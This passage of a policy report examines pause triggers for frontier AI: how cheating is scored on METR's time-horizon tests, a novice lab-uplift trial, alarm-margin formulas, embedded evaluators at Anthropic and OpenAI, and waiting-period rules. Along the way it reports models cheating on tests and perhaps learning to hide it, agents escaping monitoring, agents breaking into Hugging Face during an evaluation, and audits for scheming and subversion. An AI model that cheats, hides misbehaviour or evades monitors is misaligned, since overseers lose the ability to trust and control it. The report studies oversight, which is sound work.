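A rule that halted work at a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, would have stopped development of GPT-5.6 Sol under one way of scoring cheating and allowed it under the other two. Such a rule must therefore specify in advance how to score cheating. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a developer near the limit would have less reason to train its model not to cheat. The rule could instead void any test with too much cheating and require the developer to repeat it with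 repaired tasks, but evaluators would then also have to be confident of catching the cheating. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and it would worry more about future models that showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it.

### The trial of novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a safe approximation of Karnofsky's ideal test of a weapons adviser (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training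 but no scientific instruction.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

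The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In that group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may not have helped.

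The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Whether this result would start a pause depends on how the rule defined the threshold. If the threshold was that half of novices could finish the core tasks with a model's help, the trial would clearly show that it had not been reached, because 4 successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13 percent. If the threshold was a doubling of the novices' odds of success, the trial would be inconclusive. Whoever writes the rule would have to choose the threshold first and then work out how many volunteers a trial needs to detect it.

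Whether a trigger fires depends as much on the choice of test as on the score required. Zhang and colleagues used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and found a fourfold gain in accuracy on problems done at a computer. A trigger that required a doubling of accuracy on those problems would have fired, even though the laboratory trial showed no significant effect. The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but it didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Its result may also understate what a practiced user could do, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

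A regulator can choose a threshold score by estimating how much a given result would change the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. A regulator that considered a doubling intolerable could set the trigger at or below a fivefold improvement. But the forecasters had also expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure, so their estimate of outbreak risk also calls for caution.

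The trial's results apply only to models from mid-2025. Preparing it had taken four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The project cost $1.9 million, which is affordable for a large AI company. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes models whose weights are published. He also thinks companies should have working safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

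### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

Karnofsky's buffer has to allow for the ability that tests miss as well as the time it takes to build safeguards. If capability is on a scale where multiplying makes sense, such as time horizon, a simple formula shows where to set the alarm:

alarm level = threshold / (e × 2^(t/d))

Here *e* is the later gain from better elicitation, *t* is the time between the test and the response, and *d* is the time capability takes to double. Suppose better tools and prompts eventually make a model 1.5 times as capable as it seems in the test, the response comes four months after the test, and capability doubles every four months. Then *e* is 1.5 and 2^(*t*/*d*) is 2, so the alarm must be set at 1/(1.5 × 2), or one third, of the threshold.

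The table applies the formula to a threshold of 167 hours, with *e* fixed at 1.5. The doubling times of 89 and 207 days come from METR's two fitted trends.

| Time to respond | Doubling time | Alarm as a share of the threshold | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 207 days | 44 percent | 74 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | 33 percent | 56 hours |
| 4 months | 89 days | 26 percent | 43 hours |
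| 10 months | 4 months | 12 percent | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 percent | 14 hours |

The ten-month row shows the effect of infrequent testing. METR's template calls for new tests at least every six months, and sooner if training has used four times as much effective computing power. If a model crosses the alarm level just after a test, up to six months may pass before anyone notices, and the response then takes another four months.

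With the alarm at 56 hours, the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to three different responses. At 11.3 hours OpenAI could have carried on, at 71 hours it would have had to start preparing safeguards, and at over 270 hours it would already have been past the threshold. The formula also makes no allowance for measurement error. The top of METR's interval for the lowest estimate was about 3.5 times the estimate, and allowing for an error of that size would lower the alarm from 56 hours to about 16. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so its present tasks can't reliably measure most of the alarm levels in the table.

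The other inputs are uncertain too. Nobody knows *e* until people have found the better techniques. If the doubling time comes from models that were themselves tested with steadily improving tools, it already includes part of that gain, and the formula counts that part twice. Anthropic's first policy required a comparable margin of six times the effective computing power used in training. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods whether a test left that margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

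### False alarms and the burden of proof

A wide margin causes early alarms. If capability doubles every four months, a model family passes one third of the threshold about 6.3 months before it reaches the threshold. The response takes four of those months. If the expected gain from elicitation never comes, the safeguards will be ready more than two months before anyone needs them. That is a modest drawback if the response is to build better filters while development continues, but an immediate halt would stop development more than six months too soon.

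Some alarms will be for models that aren't dangerous. A test might catch 90 percent of models past the threshold and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. If 10 out of 200 models are past it, the test would flag 9 of them and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Developers might stop taking such a test seriously, although it could still be worth pausing when it flags a model.

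Whether a test result justifies action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting makes sense when the chance of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If a miss is only four times as bad, the chance has to be above 20 percent. A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to a halt than if it leads to a filter, so the same test result can justify a filter without justifying a halt. Filters have drawbacks too. Anthropic warned that the protections on Claude Opus 4 might sometimes block legitimate questions.

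When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. There is a strong case for placing it on the developer, which has the model, knows how hard its staff tried to elicit dangerous abilities, and profits from a release. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from testing it badly.

But developers may become unable to prove that a model is safe. Once models pass every practical test, a developer that must rule out danger would have to halt all frontier work, including work on harmless models. People who favor a full halt may welcome this, but it defeats the purpose for those who chose a conditional pause to avoid unnecessary halts. Painter suggests preparing for this by basing some triggers on incident reports or on how much a company uses AI in its research. Incident reports are hard to dismiss as artificial, but they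 arrive only after something has gone wrong. Painter also expects developers to rely more on evidence that their controls work, which is the subject of a safety case, than on evidence that a model lacks an ability.

METR's template puts the full burden on the developer, which must apply the required safeguards or halt if it can't rule out a capability. Anthropic accepted a lighter version in 2025, keeping the right to remove Claude Opus 4's extra protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, it had avoided part of the question by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold that would have required a similar analysis.

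A rule could also set the burden of proof according to how disruptive the response is. Unresolved doubt about whether a model has a capability would be enough to require filters, tighter security and a better test by a fixed date. If the developer hadn't ruled out the capability by then and still lacked adequate safeguards, it would have to halt. The deadline would stop a developer from leaving the question open indefinitely, but this approach depends on having a better test by that date, and nobody yet knows how to build one for some capabilities.

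## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

If a developer must prove that its model is below a threshold, someone outside the company has to check the proof. People call this an audit, but they use the word for four activities: testing a finished model, checking whether a company followed its own policy, reviewing its risk assessment, and working inside the company for months.

### What each kind of audit needs and can find

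Testing a finished model requires the least access. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. Apollo Research also tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with pre-release versions, according to its page *Scheming research*.

Tests like these can find dangerous abilities, and bad behavior if the model shows it during the test. They can't show how a company uses a model internally, and the version tested may differ from the one customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testing had confirmed that they worked, but the public had to rely on the company's claim.

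A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised. The auditor needs dated test results, records of who approved each decision, and evidence that the safeguards were running. With those records, an auditor could check, for example, whether Anthropic met the reassessment deadlines in its 2024 policy. But a company can comply perfectly with a weak policy, and an auditor can't find a breach of a promise to "strongly consider" pausing unless the company plainly never considered it.

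Reviewers of a risk assessment check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

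According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. A reviewer with this access can find bad reasoning, but has little chance of finding a problem that the company never investigated or never mentioned.

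An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, has a better chance of finding such problems. The evaluator can read code, follow a training run and ask the staff what worries them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Someone testing only the finished model would not have seen that monitoring system.

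### Five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, pays it, sets the scope of its work, controls publication and can dismiss it. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. It was less independent in what it could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell from this disclosure whether OpenAI changed anything.

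METR got better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A company could still weaken an unwelcome conclusion by blocking disclosure of the evidence for it.

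Developers generally choose their own evaluators and can refuse them access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI is a government body that Anthropic doesn't fund, so it is independent in most respects, but its independence is of little use if the developer can refuse the test. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

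### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

The negotiations were difficult. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

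Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticize these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

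METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. The independence of outside evaluation can therefore vary greatly from one danger to another. Anthropic can currently stop SecureBio from publishing its findings on weapons, but can't stop METR from publishing on AI agents.

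Anthropic compared the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't make them leave.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for understanding AI models. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems. It said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September.

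Apollo published the most detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of them. (Zvi Mowshowitz, also known as thezvi, writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*.) A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning secretly working against their developers' intentions.
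- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning records, including rewards and available reasoning, and partly trained versions of the models. Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

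Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects that conclusion. Under a stricter rule for interviews, Apollo may publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

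If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week outside the agreed period, Apollo might be unable to get the records to prove it. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't tell them about the monitor.

Of the other three assessors, METR will look for bad behavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second METR assessment, covering the monitors themselves, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough, and plans to study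 in 2027 how their results affect release decisions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
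| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Partly trained models and training, test and monitoring records from one large run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
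| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and he is glad it did so without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He finds it plausible that they satisfy the White House Accord, and suspects that OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning Altman's promise because it was retreating from that promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

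In an NPR story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, she said. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

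Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

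Ahmad is partly right. An evaluator who spends four months on one claim might test it better than one who can investigate anything, and few employees have access to everything. The terms are also better than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of a 61-page report and couldn't say independently what OpenAI had removed. But the restrictions defeat one of the main purposes of embedding an evaluator, which is to find problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Judging by the published terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to what Altman promised than anything at OpenAI.

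### Audit standards and levels of assurance

AI auditors lack the kind of settled common standards that let readers of a financial audit know roughly what a clean opinion means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. OpenAI published its own guide for outside evaluators in May 2026. According to Blockchain News, the guide urges them to report the tools, budgets and settings they used.

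The most developed proposal comes from AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A higher level justifies more confidence in an audit's findings. The framework recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

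Levels of assurance describe how much a reader should trust an evaluation's result, whereas Anthropic's tiers of access describe what the evaluator was allowed to see. An evaluator with excellent access but too little time can give only weak assurance. For example, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack saw sensitive internal material but had only six days on site, in three visits. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers.

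A pause rule could use such levels of audit, accepting a light one for a model far below a threshold and requiring a deeper one for a model close to it. Without defined levels, a developer could satisfy a requirement for "an independent audit" by hiring someone to run a few tests.

### Audits required by law

The developer can end any of these arrangements, a weakness that a legal requirement can fix. Illinois has gone furthest toward such a requirement with SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028.

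Annual audits are common for company accounts, but a year is a long interval for frontier AI. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual audits. Such audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company follows its procedures than to detecting that a model has reached a threshold. A law could also require an audit when a trigger fires.

The California bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints about misconduct. A registry helps a regulator find and discipline bad auditors, but it doesn't guarantee that registered auditors are competent or that developers will give them useful access.

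An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers with certified models would have had a defense against some lawsuits over harm. Such a defense gives companies a strong reason to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Amodei rejects this kind of protection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability.

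### Whether an auditor can start a pause

None of the terms at Anthropic or OpenAI allow an evaluator to stop a training run. Evaluators can investigate and publish, and then the company, its customers or a government must decide what to do. A critical report may embarrass a company into acting, but a company under competitive pressure might accept the embarrassment.

The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen when safety reviewers lack either the facts or a duty to act on them. American aviation has some of the strictest safety standards of any industry, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and FAA officials deciding what training pilots needed didn't know how powerful the software had become.

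In October 2018 a 737 Max crashed in Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already warned pilots about the problem, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346. Delegating checks to Boeing's employees was a failure of independence. Letting the planes keep flying was a separate failure, because the FAA had its own alarming estimate and the power to ground them.

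One remedy would be to let auditors order a halt, but a private nonprofit would then control projects worth billions of dollars without answering to voters or courts. It might also hesitate to use this power, since a lawsuit over a halt could bankrupt it. Developers would try harder to select lenient auditors.

A less drastic rule would require a developer near a threshold to get a favorable opinion from its auditor by a fixed date, and to halt if it didn't. Stock exchanges similarly suspend companies that fail to file audited accounts. The developer would have a reason to give the auditor good access, because withholding evidence would lead to a halt.

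Under such a rule, the finding in METR's review that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion could have halted Anthropic's work. But a developer's argument can be poor even if its model is safe, so a fair rule would give the developer time to improve the argument. It would also let a regulator settle disputes between the developer and the auditor.

### Capture, scarce expertise and secrecy

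Capture happens when people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve its interests. AI evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of researchers, and evaluators need the developers' cooperation. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but an auditor has a conflict of interest if it might one day be sold to the company it audits.

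Evaluators can reply that they don't always lose their place when they criticize a developer. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's report in May and still got the deepest access at Anthropic in October. This is one case, though, and nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make. Auditors would be more reliably protected if a regulator assigned them, paid them from a fee on all developers, and forbade their dismissal without good cause.

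The shortage of experts may be harder to fix. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Reading a random sample helps only with common problems. If 10 out of 10,000 internal records contain evidence of a serious problem and the evaluators read a random 5 percent, they have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 10. If 100 records contain such evidence, they will almost certainly see one.

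AI agents could read everything, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, said that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators also can't fully trust agents built by the company they are auditing. Krell suggests that Anthropic add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. That would require training many more evaluators, and every developer would be competing for the same people.

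Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets to rivals. The worry has some basis, because the details that make a training method valuable may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge its risks. Good security can reduce the danger. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, evaluators used company devices that never left the premises. METR (2026) says its own precautions include automated alerts, regular reviews of who has access to what, and security tests and audits at least once a year.

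Technology can protect some of the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during testing. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a private testing arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Methods like these work for tests with fixed questions and answers, but an evaluator who wants to know why a monitor was switched off still has to read the records and talk to the people who were there.

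## What a pause stops and what ends it

A rule that halts a developer's work after an unfavorable audit has to specify which work stops. The early company policies that METR compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment. But development includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of finished models in research. A company could stop one of these and truthfully announce a pause while the danger that prompted it kept growing.

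### Five things a pause can stop

Stopping pretraining prevents a new base model and any latent abilities it would have had, but the developer can keep improving existing models and using them for research. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model in November 2026, it continued small-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that such a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he considers slightly too low.

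A pause on reinforcement learning stops the stage of training that turns a model into a capable agent and can also teach it to cheat. Such a pause is the natural response if a developer finds that training is making a model more deceptive. But the developer could still pretrain a larger base model, which might be dangerous after very little further training.

Barring internal use protects against a model that might sabotage its developer's work or break out of the developer's systems, but someone could still steal the weights. The rule must also say whether testing counts as use, because testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But a developer that can't run the model at all can't find out whether its new safeguards work, so a sensible rule would allow tests on isolated computers.

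A narrower rule bars a model only from helping to build its successors. This slows the cycle in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under this rule, though, customers could still misuse the model, and it could escape while doing other work.

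Withholding release makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Staff can still use an unreleased model, so the risks of theft, sabotage and faster AI research remain. The public also knows less about what the most capable models can do.

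### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. They would start with the simplest and move to rules that are better in principle but harder to administer.

The simplest pause temporarily stops all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

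Under a looser rule, a company would have to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its computing power on outside inference and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including training. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It would then have little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read it. But any capability advances it did publish would help developers everywhere.

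These shares don't set the pace of progress. If a company doubles its total computing power, the remaining 5 percent doubles too, and better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to adjust the shares based on measured capabilities, perhaps using a version of Epoch AI's index that includes private tests.

Another option limits which models a company may use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues' best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least several months earlier, perhaps nine. This would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve their own aims. Auditors would need to recognize AI research, which is difficult because much of it looks like ordinary programming. The group would use either this rule or the computing shares, but not both.

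The most ambitious option is to keep risk below a set limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. That limit would still permit a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Companies could choose how to stay below it. Rivals might agree, for instance, to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, which would lower the assessed risk for all of them. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run version would be ideal, but they warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government.

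### Waiting periods

One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage Lifland quotes, he proposes that developers be legally required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to Diario TI, safety work would be exempt.

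Anthropic has adopted a 14-day pause as an experiment. The pause begins when training ends and applies to each new model that advances the frontier. During the pause, staff can use the model for security and safety research if the company has cleared it for internal use. Mynavi News explains that the pause gives human researchers time to study the model.

The waiting period is a hybrid because a capability condition starts it but it ends after a fixed time. A developer knows in advance how long it will last and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe. But the developer may use the model when the time is up, even if the researchers have learned nothing reassuring. The agency's power to extend the wait could make the pause fully conditional if the law specified what the agency should look for.

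Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new generation of AI has to wait, but shorter than all the waits combined because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't.

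Lifland got similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the same group's model, so they don't confirm each other independently. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

A real rule might exempt small improvements. Suppose a model has to wait only if it scores at least five points higher than the previous one on some index. A developer could bring out five models, each two points better than the last, without ever having to wait, even though the fifth would be ten points better than the developer's original model. The rule should therefore compare each model with the last one that completed a wait. It should also cover partly trained versions, or a developer could use a model for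 research while claiming it was still in training.

Other critics want much more than a longer wait. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic is like a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 but has to stop the car.

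The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period but thinks it should begin only when the developer releases the model to the public. Adam Yedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that Patel considers public release less dangerous than using the model to build its successor, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't use a model to improve its successors while it was withholding that model from the public. But a company in a hurry might release a model too early so that the waiting period starts sooner.

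### One model under each rule

On June 1, a hypothetical company discovers that a model in training has crossed a threshold for automated AI research. The training has been using half the company's computing power and needs one more month to finish. The necessary safeguards, a monitoring system and better security, will be ready in five months, on November 1.

| Rule | Training ends | Company may use the model for AI research from | Safeguards ready by then? |
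|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt until safeguards are ready | December 1 | December 1 | Yes |
| 70 percent for outside inference, 25 percent for safety | April 1 | April 1 | Yes, five months earlier |
| Only models at least nine months old | July 1 | April 1 | Yes, five months earlier |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | July 1, if assessors allow it | July 1 or November 1, depending on the assessors | Uncertain |
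| 60- to 90-day wait | July 1 | August 30 to September 29 | No |
| 14-day wait | July 1 | July 15 | No |

The full halt works if it lasts until the safeguards are ready. But if the company had to spend all its computing power on outside customers, it would have none left to build and test the monitoring system, and the halt could last much longer than five months. It would need an exception for that work.

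Under the computing shares, the company has only a tenth as much computing power for training as before, so the last month of training takes ten months. If the training run had been using 20 percent of the company's computing power instead of half, that last month would take only four and end on October 1, before the safeguards were ready.

The nine-month rule leaves a comfortable margin, but it covers only AI research. From July 1 the company could release the model or use it for other work without any of the new safeguards. If the safeguards were six months late, research use could also begin before they were ready.

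Suppose assessors estimate the monthly risk of using the model for research at 3 percent without the safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Under a 1 percent ceiling, the company couldn't use the model for research until November 1. If a different team estimated the risk without safeguards at 0.9 percent, the company could begin on July 1. No existing test could show which team was right.

Amodei's wait would end one to two months too soon unless the agency extended it. His separate proposal would let authorities block models that pass a threshold without matching safeguards, which would cover the remaining time. With Patel's amendment, a 60-day wait would last until November 30 if the company released the model on October 1, but the amendment would make no difference if the company released it on July 1.

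### Conditions that could end a pause

A pause that should last until safeguards work needs a release condition, such as a completed safety case, a monitoring milestone, an auditor's finding or a vote.

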